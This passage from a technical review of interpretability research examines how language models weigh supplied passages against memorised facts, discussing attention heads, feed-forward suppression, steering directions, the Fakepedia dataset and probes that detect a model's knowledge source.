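| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

The last two heads supported the remembered answer when the context was one false sentence, but supported the false answer when it was a paragraph. Two of four heads in one small model are limited evidence about heads in general, but they show that a head with a strong effect on one kind of prompt can have the opposite effect on another.

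The reversal may partly reflect the remembered answer's probability before any heads were removed. After a coherent paragraph, that probability was only about 0.03, so it had much more room to rise than to fall, and almost any damage to the network might raise it. This could also explain a broader pattern that Li and colleagues report, in which removing nearly any layer's attention or feed-forward part lowered the probability of the correct capital when there was no passage and raised it when the passage was coherent. The low starting probability can't be the whole explanation, because removing the first two heads in the table made the false answer more likely even after a paragraph.

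Li and colleagues use "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory" to mean that an influential head can contribute to both recall from memory and use of context, and that its input determines which contribution matters more. This differs from the usual meaning of superposition in interpretability research, which is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

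They show how this could arise in a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. The first head marks the word that followed an earlier occurrence of a trigger word. The second head attends both to that word and to the subject of a stored fact, and a single matrix determines what it writes:

$$W = C_3 \sum_k u_k e_k^\top + C_4 \sum_s u_{g(s)} e_s^\top$$

The first sum copies an ordinary word $k$, and the second maps a subject $s$ to its stored answer $g(s)$. This is the associative memory from the small-model studies, with two sets of pairs stored in one matrix. $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the head attends to the marked word and to the subject. The head gives the remembered answer when $e^{C_1}C_3 < e^{C_2}C_4$ and copies the marked word otherwise. With $C_3 = C_4 = 1$, $C_1 = 2$ and $C_2 = 1$, the two sides are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the model copies.

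Removing the first head stops the second from finding the word to copy, so the second head recalls the stored fact instead. A method that labelled both as context heads and removed them would destroy recall along with copying. Li and colleagues prove that training can produce the mixed head under simplifying assumptions, such as linear attention and a first layer that has already learned its task. Their proof makes mixed heads plausible in a large model but doesn't show that Gemma's heads work this way.

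Heads showed the same kind of interaction in Gemma. Removing any one of several heads helped memory, but removing more of them together did not always help more. The correct answer's probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 without the top-ranked head and to 0.24 without the top three, but only to 0.14 without the top ten. Jin and colleagues' pruning also had uneven results for Gemma. Pruning heads chosen on 200 examples raised accuracy on capitals after a coherent paragraph from 1.1 to 88.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy on book authors from 73.0 to 33.3 per cent even without a passage.

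Li and colleagues' method, JuICE, selects only heads whose effect has the same direction with no passage, with one false sentence and with a coherent paragraph. It records these heads' outputs in a first run and adds scaled copies of them in a second, so changes to earlier heads can't alter the correction. With heads chosen using only facts about capitals, Gemma's average accuracy after a coherent paragraph rose from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent across six kinds of fact, including athletes' sports and company founders. Some heads therefore have an effect that holds across formats and subjects.

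### Separate circuits and mixed heads

Mixed heads seem to contradict the view that memory and context use largely distinct circuits whose signals coexist in the residual stream. Jin and colleagues' two groups of heads fit that view, as do the two logits that rise together in GPT-2 small. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model has learned two contradictory facts and must answer without a passage. It similarly suggests that distinct circuits extract the two facts and that the more strongly activated circuit determines the answer. The paper calls a universal circuit for such conflicts unlikely, because heads that recurred across many examples had only a modest effect.

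But one head can carry separate signals for memory and context. If a head writes $2u_{\text{Paris}} + 3u_{\text{Rome}}$, both answers can be read off along their own directions. Different heads could also handle memory and context on every prompt, while the membership of the two groups changes from prompt to prompt. The findings contradict each other only if "distinct circuits" means that each head keeps the same role on every prompt. The reversals in Gemma are evidence against that stronger claim, and Jin and colleagues' experiments don't establish it, because they used one type of conflict to identify the heads.

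Following the signals may then be more useful than labelling the heads. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* proposes tracing knowledge from memory and context as a flow of entities through the network. According to the paper, an ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this because it cannot adapt to entities specified after it has been trained.

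### Copying words that have nothing to do with the question

A passage can influence the output even when it doesn't contain the answer. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) put a short text in front of factual questions and compared the logits with and without the text. The text was a related fact ("Japan is in Asia" before a question about Greece's continent), an unrelated fact or a single random word such as "Promotion". Each time, the models assigned higher logits to the word that had appeared. Its probability usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001 and could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. They call this effect contextual entrainment.

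Induction heads copy a word only after a repeated cue, whereas entrainment requires only that the word appeared earlier. The meaning of the earlier text still affects the strength of entrainment, since false statements such as "Japan is in Africa" had a larger effect than true ones. Added text can also improve the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B continued "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football", but preferred "Spanish" when a sentence about the language of Russia came first.

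Niu and colleagues then searched for the responsible heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each of its 1,024 heads a switch and trained the switches together to raise the correct answer's logit as far as possible above the distracting word's while switching off few heads. Unlike scoring each head separately, this accounts for interactions between heads.

For questions about capitals, the search selected 36 heads. The table shows averages over the test questions:

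| | All heads, no added text | All heads, with added text | 36 heads off, with added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 37.5 | 1,290 |

Switching off the heads lowered the distracting word's logit by about 5 and raised the correct answer's by only about 0.5. So the heads mainly support the distracting word, and the network still recalls capitals well without them. The correct answer had an average rank of 1.00 throughout, so entrainment almost never changed the answer to these questions. It may matter more when a model is less sure of the fact. Switching off the heads lowered performance on arithmetic, spelling correction and translation by at most about 3 per cent, which shows that the model can use examples in its prompt without them.

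The search selected different heads for different relations, with some overlap. The number ranged from 30 for a country's language to 110 for the company that makes a product. Niu and colleagues conclude that these heads are specific to a task rather than to a model, and that Jin and colleagues' fixed labels can't account for this. The conclusion is reasonable, but the search also rewards small sets. If several heads could serve the same function, it might keep one for capitals and another for languages even when both heads contribute to both relations.

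Because of entrainment, a higher logit for a word in the passage doesn't prove that the model took its answer from the passage. If the passage mentions Paris incidentally and the model recalls Paris from memory, that mention could still raise the word's logit.

### What a fixed list of heads can detect

Labels for attention heads are most reliable when researchers selected the heads for a consistent effect across several kinds of prompt, as in JuICE. Labels based on a single kind of conflict carry over to similar facts, such as from capitals to official languages, but become unreliable when the subject changes or when a sentence becomes a coherent paragraph. "Suppresses a copied word" describes the two late heads in GPT-2 small better than "memory head" does. This description held when Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other opening words, though the size of the effect varied,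 and strengthening the heads had much less effect outside a few product categories.

Suppose a detector adds up the influence of the four heads that Li and colleagues list, and treats a positive total as a sign of recall. If the heads' separate effects on the false answer were additive, the total would be $0.18 + 0.16 + 0.13 + 0.11 = 0.58$ for a single false sentence and $0.04 + 0.08 - 0.17 - 0.13 = -0.18$ for a coherent paragraph. The real effects aren't simply additive, but a detector with fixed weights could still fail in this way on fluent text, which is what a retrieval system usually supplies.

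High accuracy on capitals is therefore weak evidence that such a detector works. Its designers would need to test it on subjects and formats that were not used to choose the heads, and repeat the test for each model. Most of the heads described here come from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. According to *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), no earlier study had compared conflict circuits in a base model with those in its instruction-tuned version.

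Some heads may also be informative only when memory and context disagree. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) studied models that take both images and text, and found that a small set of heads in the upper layers resolves conflicts between the model's stored knowledge and the image. The model uses these heads specifically when the two conflict. If text-only models do the same, a detector that relied on such heads would get little signal when the passage and memory both give Paris as the answer.

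## How context changes what feed-forward layers contribute

A supplied passage could leave recall unchanged and determine the model's answer only by adding a stronger signal. In GPT-2 small, the logits for the remembered and supplied answers rise together, which fits this view, but the remembered answer's logit might have risen further without the passage. Attention writes to the same vectors that feed-forward layers read, so a passage could also change what those layers add.

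The key-value formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the input $(1,0,1)$ matched the key $(1,0,1)$ with an activation of 2, which gave Paris a logit of 6. Suppose attention to a passage about Rome adds $(-1,0,-0.5)$ to the input. The activation falls to 0.5, so the layer contributes only 1.5 to Paris's logit, a quarter as much as before, even though the weights still hold the fact.

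### Less influence when the passage is correct

Two studies compared causal tracing with and without a passage that contained the correct answer. *From RAGs to rich parameters* (Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) used short passages written by GPT-4. On 50 prompts, the average indirect effect of feed-forward outputs at the last subject token in Llama-2-7B fell from 0.2 without a passage to 0.0375 with one. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,200 prompts and found that the effect at this token fell about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. Both papers conclude that the models answer mostly from the passage and hardly use their memory.

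The tracing results are weaker evidence than they look. Wadhwa and colleagues added noise only to the subject when there was no passage, but to both the subject and the whole passage when there was one. Restoring one output then repairs a smaller part of the damage, so the measured effect of restoring it could shrink even if the feed-forward layers behaved the same way in both cases.

Wadhwa and colleagues also blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the question. With a passage present, this lowered the answer's probability by less than 5 per cent. But the fall could be this small even if recall is fully active. If memory adds 6 to the logit for Paris and the passage adds 7, Paris has a logit of 13. If Rome has a logit of 1, removing memory's contribution would still leave Paris with more than 99 per cent of the probability the two share.

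### Entities in text and in images

A more direct test uses vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) paired celebrities, buildings and artworks with false statements about them, making 37,970 pairs. Each prompt gave the false statement in text, then either named the entity or showed a picture of it, and asked a question about it.

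They tested seven models and filtered the pairs separately for each. A pair stayed in only if the model could name the entity in the picture and could recall the true fact from both the name and the picture when no passage contradicted it. This left between 1,088 pairs (Ministral-3-8B) and 2,600 (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) in the models for which the paper's totals are clearest. The table gives the percentage of answers that came from memory, first for named entities and then for pictured ones:

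| Model | Building's country | Celebrity's occupation | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 → 83 | 10 → 25 | 6 → 37 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4 → 3 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 → 35 | 26 → 61 | 4 → 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35 → 56 | 14 → 22 | 15 → 24 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 89 → 99 | 49 → 77 | 26 → 75 |

In most models, a picture made answers from memory more common. The largest gap, for building locations in Gemma-3-12B, was measured on 224 pairs and has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 75 to 86 points. Gemma-3-27B is the exception, with little difference or a small one in the other direction. Size alone can't explain this, because the largest Qwen model still has a gap.

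Paraselli and colleagues describe a preference for context when entities are named and for memory when they are pictured. Ministral-3-8B doesn't fit this pattern, since it usually gave the remembered country even when the prompt named the building. Post-training may be part of the reason. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models answered from memory 21 percentage points more often than their base versions on average, while post-training of Qwen3 lowered the rate by 13 points. The gap between named and pictured entities also depends on the type of fact. For birth years, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory 2.9 per cent of the time in both formats.

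### Is recall weaker for names, or does the passage suppress it?

To measure which answer a model favoured, Paraselli and colleagues used the margin

$$M = \log P(y_p) - \log P(y_c)$$

where $y_p$ is the remembered answer and $y_c$ is the answer in the passage. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, the margin is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A negative margin favours the passage.

They first removed feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens, five consecutive layers at a time, in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-8B. For pictures, this moved the margin strongly towards the passage, mostly in the early layers of Qwen and Gemma and around layers 9 to 14 of Ministral. The effect was much smaller for names. Removing outputs from eight layers at a time gave similar results, but removing them from fewer than five moved Gemma's margin for pictures slightly towards memory. Most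 answers after the removal still matched either memory or the passage, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the shift.

At least two things could explain why feed-forward layers matter less for names. They might always add less remembered information for a name than for a picture, so information from the passage easily overrides it. Or they might add just as much by default, but less when the name's tokens attend to the passage.

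A second experiment separates these explanations. Paraselli and colleagues stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the passage, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. They left all other attention intact, so the last position could still copy the false answer. They then repeated the run with the same block, but replaced the feed-forward outputs at the entity's tokens with those from the normal run.

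Suppose the margin is −3 in the normal run and rises to +1 with attention blocked. If recall is simply weak for names, the feed-forward outputs should be similar in both runs, and restoring the normal outputs in the blocked run should leave the margin near +1. If attention to the passage was suppressing recall, the normal outputs are the suppressed ones, and restoring them should return the margin to nearly −3.

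The results fit suppression. Blocking attention from a name to the passage moved the margin strongly towards memory in all three models, and restoring the normal feed-forward outputs removed most of that shift. For pictures, both changes had little effect. This is the best evidence in these studies that a passage reduces recall inside feed-forward layers, because the experiment changes attention and then tests whether the effect passes through those layers.

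Blocking attention in the later layers as well slightly reduced the shift towards memory. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that remembered information builds up where the passage mentions the entity, and that late attention can then bring it over. Similarly, Jin and colleagues saw that in GPT-2 XL, attention to "France" in a false statement helped the model recall Paris.

Removing feed-forward outputs had a much smaller effect in Gemma-3-27B, which does not show the gap. Blocking attention to the passage moved this model's margin towards memory for both names and pictures, so it seems to suppress recall in both formats.

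The results for birth years are harder to interpret. Removing feed-forward outputs didn't move the margin towards the passage for names or for pictures. The passage may suppress recall in both cases, or the model may recall birth years through other components. Paraselli and colleagues report only ablation for this relation, and ablation alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why pictures escape

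A model can read a name in its first layers, but it may need many layers to work out which building a picture shows. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that 11 of 14 vision-language models recalled facts less well than the language models they were built on. The models with large losses identified the pictured entity too late to make full use of the layers that recall facts. Paraselli and colleagues propose that late recognition also prevents suppression, because the early layers can't match the picture to the name in the passage. The two accounts are in some tension, since feed-forward layers must recognise the picture well enough to recall a fact about it but not well enough to match it to the passage. The filter helps here because it kept only entities whose facts the model could recall from the picture.

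To test the role of timing, Paraselli and colleagues took the vectors at the picture's tokens from a later layer of a run without the false statement and inserted them into the first layer. This gave the model a more finished representation of the entity from the start. The share of answers from memory fell close to the rate for names, though in Ministral, vectors from some of the latest layers also produced more answers that matched neither source.

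They also replaced the name in the passage with a picture, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". The model then answered from memory more often when the question named the entity and less often when the question showed the same picture. This reduction was smaller with a different picture of the same entity. Suppression therefore seems to need a close match between how the entity appears in the passage and in the question.

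Asking the models to identify the entity and reason before answering didn't reliably close the gap between pictures and names. In Ministral-3-8B, the share of answers from memory fell from 62 to 33 per cent for pictures and from 32 to 2.5 per cent for names, so the gap stayed at about 30 points.

### Does suppression require a conflict?

Paraselli and colleagues describe the attention heads as detecting a conflict and then suppressing recall. Their experiments show that attention to a contradictory passage suppresses recall, but not that the contradiction is the cause. A passage that agrees with memory, or is irrelevant to the question, might also reduce feed-forward contributions.

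There are some signs that supplying a passage reduces a model's use of recall even when the passage does not contradict what the model has learned. In the two tracing studies, the passages agreed with facts the models had learned, but the measured effect of the subject still fell. Jeripity Venkata cites work in which six language models did not use an answer they had learned in more than 60 per cent of cases when the prompt included a passage, even an irrelevant one. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) considers a different trigger, in which the model evaluates whether the passage is relevant and contains an answer it can copy. Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by repeating the attention-blocking experiment with agreeing and irrelevant passages.

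The model can also lose an answer much later in the network. *CoRect* (2026) tracked correct answers through the layers for 500 questions with knowledge conflicts. In 154 of them, the correct answer appeared in the middle layers but was lost by the end. Here the model has already retrieved the answer, whereas suppression at the entity's tokens weakens recall before the answer forms.

### Entropy neurons

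Some feed-forward units in the last layer, called entropy neurons, may affect copying without storing either answer. They mainly change how evenly the model spreads probability over its vocabulary, and have less effect on which words rank highest. They write mostly in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The final normalisation rescales the whole vector, so adding length in one of these directions shrinks everything else. For example, if a useful component of length 3 gains a component of length 4 in such a direction, the total length becomes 5, and the useful component shrinks to 60 per cent of its previous size after normalisation. Logits of 6 and 1 for Paris and Rome become 3.6 and 0.6, and Paris's share of their joint probability falls from 99 to 95 per cent.

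Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for these units in five models of up to 8 billion parameters. They selected units whose value vectors $v_i$ had a low variance of cosine similarity with the vocabulary's output vectors, and a high value of

$$\rho_i = \frac{\lVert V_0^\top v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here $V_0$ contains the directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so $\rho_i$ is the share of the unit's output that lies in those directions. In Phi-1.5, this method identified 12 of the last layer's 8,192 units.

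Each prompt contained a false statement, then repeated it without the last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Tighidet and colleagues set the selected units to their average activations and checked whether each answer still came from the same source. As a control, they did the same to 100 random sets of other units.

The source changed in 1.0 per cent of Phi-1.5's answers and in 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the other models' answers. This was more than with almost all the random sets for Phi-1.5, GPT-2 and Llama-3-8B, but more than with only about 91 per cent of them for Mistral-7B and 92 per cent for Pythia-1.4B.

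Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons inhibit copying from context. Most of the evidence comes from answers that originally matched neither source. In Phi-1.5, 2.5 per cent of these switched to the passage's answer, compared with 0.3 per cent in the controls. In Llama-3-8B, 6.2 per cent switched, compared with 0.2 per cent in the controls. Answers from memory rarely switched. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.5 per cent did, fewer than the 0.9 per cent for random units. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern. There, 2.2 per cent of answers from memory switched, compared with 0.6 per cent in the controls, and the rest showed no increase.

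So these units may make copying slightly less likely, but they are weak evidence for a general mechanism that controls the use of memory and context. Shrinking all logits equally can't change which word ranks first, so the switches must come from the units' other, smaller effects. Larger interventions had larger effects. Setting Llama-3-8B's entropy neurons to unusually high activations changed the source of 99.5 per cent of its answers, but we can infer little from this about what the neurons do at normal levels.

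### One direction that controls the choice

A single signal could also determine whether the model uses memory or the passage. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for one in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*. They gave a model the same false passage and question twice, once with an instruction to ignore the passage and once with an instruction to use only the passage. They counted a pair as correct only if the model gave the remembered answer when told to ignore the passage and the passage's answer when told to use it.

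One study fine-tuned the attention components of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples from Fakepedia, a set of paragraphs that contradict known facts. It then ran two versions of a prompt and copied attention outputs at the last token from one run to the other. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. However, the passage's answer was hard to read from the vectors until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier layers carry the choice of source and later ones retrieve the answer. The remembered answer and the passage's answer also entered through partly different layers, though both needed layer 24.

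Next, they searched for a single direction $u$ in the residual stream after layer 16. With $P = uu^\top$, they replaced one run's component along $u$ with the other's:

$$\tilde{h}_t = (I - P)\,h_t + P\,h_s$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector they edit, and $h_s$ is the vector from the run with the opposite instruction. They trained $u$ so that this replacement would make the model give the other run's answer. For example, if $u = (1,0)$, $h_t = (2,5)$ and $h_s = (-3,4)$, the result is $(-3,5)$, so only the first coordinate changes.

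Minder and colleagues could then remove the instruction and set the coordinate by hand, to 6 for the passage and −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model got 83 per cent of pairs right this way, compared with 95 per cent with the written instructions. The same direction worked in the original instruct model, which reached 73 per cent without examples, and in the base model when the prompt contained ten examples. It failed in the base model without examples and was fairly ineffective in a fine-tuned base model. They also found directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, but had to search for each one separately, so the transfer is only between versions of one model family.

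A single direction can control both recall and the use of context even if the two draw on separate stores. Suppose the coordinate $z$ scales two contributions, so that memory adds $6\,\sigma(-z)$ to the score for Paris and the passage adds $7\,\sigma(z)$ to the score for Rome, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1. At $z = 6$ Rome gets almost 7 and Paris almost nothing, and at $z = -6$ Paris gets almost 6. Changing $z$ changes the size of each contribution, but the fact is still stored in the weights and the false statement is still in the prompt.

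The steering results are also evidence against complete suppression. Minder and colleagues changed only the last position, after layer 16, and could still obtain the remembered answer. If the passage had removed all trace of the fact at the subject's tokens, later layers would have had to recall it some other way. The passage may only weaken recall, or its own mention of the subject may supply the fact. Suppression may also be weaker in these experiments because the models and prompts differ from those of Paraselli and colleagues.

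### Do models use such a direction on their own?

Successful steering shows that a direction can change the answer, but the unedited model might select between context and memory in another way. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested this by varying how authoritative a false claim sounds. For example, one prompt says that the grass is definitely purple, and another presents the same claim as an unverified rumour. The models followed the false claim more often when it sounded authoritative.

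Shih and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the difference between the vectors for high- and low-authority prompts, using only prompts in which the claim was true. They then swapped the values along this direction between paired prompts with false claims, at eight layers. They report that the swaps closed 68 per cent of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen2.5-7B, 56 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent in OLMo-2-7B. These figures add the effects of swapping in both directions, so two complete swaps would score 200 per cent. On average, each swap closed 34, 28 and 15 per cent of the gap. Swaps along random directions closed far less, and the swapped values came from ordinary prompts, so the result is good evidence that the models use this information.

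The direction depended heavily on the task. For questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9 per cent of the gap, compared with 57 per cent for one learned from materials. Minder and colleagues suggest that a single subspace may be fundamental to how models choose a source, and their direction carried over to arithmetic. But they trained their direction to change answers in a model they had fine-tuned for the task, so the two methods may find different signals.

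Shih and colleagues also transferred directions between two tasks, one on facts about countries and one on facts about US states. The direction from one task identified high-authority prompts in the other almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.995. Yet swapping values along that direction at any single layer changed how often the model followed the passage by at most 3.8 percentage points. Swaps at several layers might have a larger effect, as they did for colours.

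### What a detector would measure

If a passage suppresses recall, low feed-forward activity at the subject's tokens may be a result of grounding rather than evidence of a separate pathway. A detector based on this activity would measure how much recall remains after the model has processed the passage. It could work well on named entities but fail on pictures, where more recall remains. For example, with a threshold set on names, it might label a pictured building's location as recalled when the model had copied it from the passage, because the passage's signal can be stronger even when recall is strong.

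Activity can also be low because the model does not know the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that GPT-2 and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors in their test, even without a contradictory passage. These models' low rate of remembered answers on those questions is therefore not evidence that the passage suppressed recall.

A detector that reads Minder and colleagues' control direction would measure which source the model is set to use, and one that reads Shih and colleagues' direction would measure how authoritative the passage sounds. A model can process an authoritative-sounding passage and still answer from memory, so even a perfect measure of authority wouldn't identify the source of an answer.

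Suppression could still help with the hardest case, in which the passage and memory both give Paris. If an agreeing passage also weakens recall, the feed-forward layers' contribution would change even though the answer stays the same. But if an irrelevant passage weakens recall just as much, the detector would report grounding when the answer could only have come from memory.

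## Detectors trained on contradictions between context and memory

To train a detector, researchers need answers that they already know came from context or from memory. They can get these easily by giving the model a context that contradicts what it has memorized, because the answer then shows which source the model used. They can then train a classifier to predict the source from the model's internal activity. However, the classifier learns only from contradictions, usually ones that researchers wrote in a single format.

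### The Fakepedia dataset

Monea and colleagues built Fakepedia, a collection of paragraphs that contradict facts GPT-2 XL can recall. They started with ParaRel, a set of 27,610 facts with sentence templates, and kept the 5,327 for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true answer first. For each fact, they chose the four false answers of the same kind to which GPT-2 XL gave the lowest probability. This produced 21,308 false claims, such as that Nintendo developed Apple's iOS 8. GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote paragraphs that presented these claims as true. In a sample of 100 paragraphs, annotators judged that 79 per cent stated the false claim without supporting the true fact. Automatic filters raised this to 97 per cent in a new sample, but left only 6,090 paragraphs.

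Some paragraphs still mention the true answer. The one about iOS 8 praises Nintendo's partnership with Apple, so a model that answers "Apple" could have copied the word from the paragraph.

A second version of the dataset requires two steps of reasoning. For example, a paragraph says that Yahoo makes the system software of the Wii U, a games console, and a final sentence says that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. The model has to combine the two statements to conclude that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano. Monea and colleagues sampled 5,340 paragraphs of this kind.

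They asked chat models to choose between the true answer and the passage's answer, sometimes with an instruction to rely only on the passage. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the passage, where random guessing would score 50:

| Model | Direct, with instruction | Direct, without | Two-step, with instruction | Two-step, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92 | 90 | 60 | 49 |
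| Zephyr-7B | 58 | 52 | 10 | 8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 84 | 70 | 82 | 58 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 | 73 | 71 | 50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28 | 1 | 50 | 5 |

These models are old, but the differences between them show that a model's size and general ability predict little about which source it will use. The answer format also mattered. When Llama-2-7B completed a sentence instead of choosing between two options, 58.9 per cent of its answers to the direct paragraphs matched the passage.

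### Tracing grounded and ungrounded answers

Monea and colleagues then used masked grouped causal tracing to look for internal differences between grounded and ungrounded answers. Unlike ordinary causal tracing, this method replaces the subject's tokens with a special end-of-text token instead of adding noise to them, because results with noise had depended heavily on its type and amount. It also restores a whole group of internal states at once. In these experiments, each group contained the states at one token position in every layer.

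Monea and colleagues divide a group's indirect effect by the total effect, so a score of 0.5 means restoring the group recovers half of the probability that the corruption removed. Grouping the layers made tracing 48 times faster for GPT-2 XL and 32 times faster for Llama-2-7B, but the result no longer shows which layers matter.

In both models, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token had a large effect on ungrounded answers, but no single component stood out for grounded ones. Monea and colleagues conclude that ungrounded answers involve recall by feed-forward layers at that token, while grounding is spread through the network. The contrast was less clear in an earlier Llama model, which had a more distributed pattern for both kinds of answer.

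The result for grounding could partly be an artifact of the method. The tracing covers the subject and the tokens that follow it. If "the subject" means the subject's name in the question, as the prompt layout suggests, the passage comes earlier, and its vectors are identical in the normal and corrupted runs. Restoring them would change nothing, so the method would miss any computation at the passage's tokens. Studies that intervened directly on attention heads did find a few that strongly influence copying.

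### The Fakepedia classifier

Monea and colleagues built their detector using 4,000 of GPT-2 XL's answers to the direct paragraphs, half of them grounded. For each answer, they measured the effects of attention outputs, feed-forward outputs and residual-stream vectors at six groups of positions, giving 18 features: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, and the first, middle and last tokens after it. They trained XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, on 3,200 of the answers and tested it on the other 800.

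The classifier labelled 92.8 per cent of the test answers correctly. Its most useful feature was the feed-forward effect at the last subject token, which accounted for 23.4 per cent of the total importance, almost twice as much as the next feature. A simpler classifier that used only the answer's probabilities in the normal and corrupted runs reached 76.3 per cent. It therefore achieved about 26 of the 43 percentage points above guessing without restoring any states, and the tracing features added about 17.

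This is good evidence that the two kinds of answer differ internally in GPT-2 XL. However, Monea and colleagues don't report a baseline that uses only the text of the prompt, or a split that keeps paragraphs about the same subject together. They also count any answer other than the passage's as ungrounded, so Naples would fall into the same class as Paris. The classifier therefore detects a failure to use the passage rather than recall itself.

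The method is also awkward to use. If the subject has three tokens and five more follow it, tracing three kinds of state at all eight positions takes 24 restored runs, plus the normal and corrupted ones. The operator has to know which tokens name the subject, and the answer must come immediately after the prompt, which rules out most long answers. The detector can run before the user sees the answer, but only after the model has computed the answer's first token, because it measures that token's probability.

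Comparing strings would also be easier than tracing. Monea and colleagues labeled each answer by checking it against the false one in the passage, and anyone who has both candidate answers can do the same. A detector would be more useful when the passage and memory agree, but Fakepedia contains no such cases.

### Probes that read the prompt

A probe needs only one run of the model and can make its prediction before the model starts to answer. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They also used ParaRel, but defined memory as whatever the model answers without a passage, even if it is false. They then put a false statement before the same incomplete sentence, as in "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". They labeled the answer "Amazon" as memory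 and "Microsoft" as context, and discarded all other answers.

The models mostly followed the false statement, so Tighidet and colleagues dropped many of those examples to balance the two classes, leaving about 2,000 prompts per model. They trained separate probes on attention outputs, feed-forward unit activations and feed-forward outputs. Each probe read one token: the false answer, the last token of the subject in the question, or the last token of the relation ("owned by").

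To test whether the probes worked on new kinds of fact, they divided the relations into eight groups, such as geography, companies and religion. They trained on seven groups and tested on the eighth, and made sure that similar subjects and objects did not appear in both sets. The best reported accuracy was 87 per cent, for Pythia-1.4B at the relation token in layer 15. Feed-forward activations predicted the source better than attention outputs did. The probes did better than chance even at the tokens of the false answer, before the model had processed the question.

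Holding out whole groups makes this a stronger test than a random split, but the average still depends mostly on a few topics because Tighidet and colleagues weight each group by its size. Geography and language have 2,815 examples, while musical instruments have 13. The results also varied with which examples they randomly dropped to balance the classes, with a standard deviation of up to 11 percentage points, though they say their conclusions held for every choice.

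A probe could also succeed by detecting how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that subjects appeared more often in the Pile, a large collection of training text, when the model answered from memory than when it answered from context. A probe that detected only familiarity would therefore label many answers correctly. As a control, the researchers trained probes on the first token of the prompt, and accuracy was about 50 per cent. But the first token often contains only part of the subject's name. The last token of the subject's first mention would be a better control, because by then the model has processed the full name but not the false answer.

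### Detecting a conflict and predicting the source

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained one set of probes to detect a conflict between a passage and the model's memory, and another to predict which source the model would use. They separated the two tasks because a model's activations could indicate a conflict before they indicate which answer it will give. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B on questions with a supporting or contradictory passage. Both kinds of probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, so they work before the model writes anything.

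On NQSwap, a dataset of questions with altered passages, a probe detected conflicts in Llama-3-8B with 90 per cent accuracy. It performed at chance in the early layers, improved from about layer 8 and peaked at layer 14. Other probes predicted whether the model's answer would come from the passage or from memory, using only passages that contradicted the remembered answer. These probes peaked later, at about layers 16 to 17. The 90 per cent figure applies only to detecting conflicts, and the paper plots the source probes' scores by layer without stating their best accuracy.

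Zhao and colleagues infer that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. The order of the peaks fits this, but it doesn't show that the choice depends on the conflict signal, since the passage could produce each one independently.

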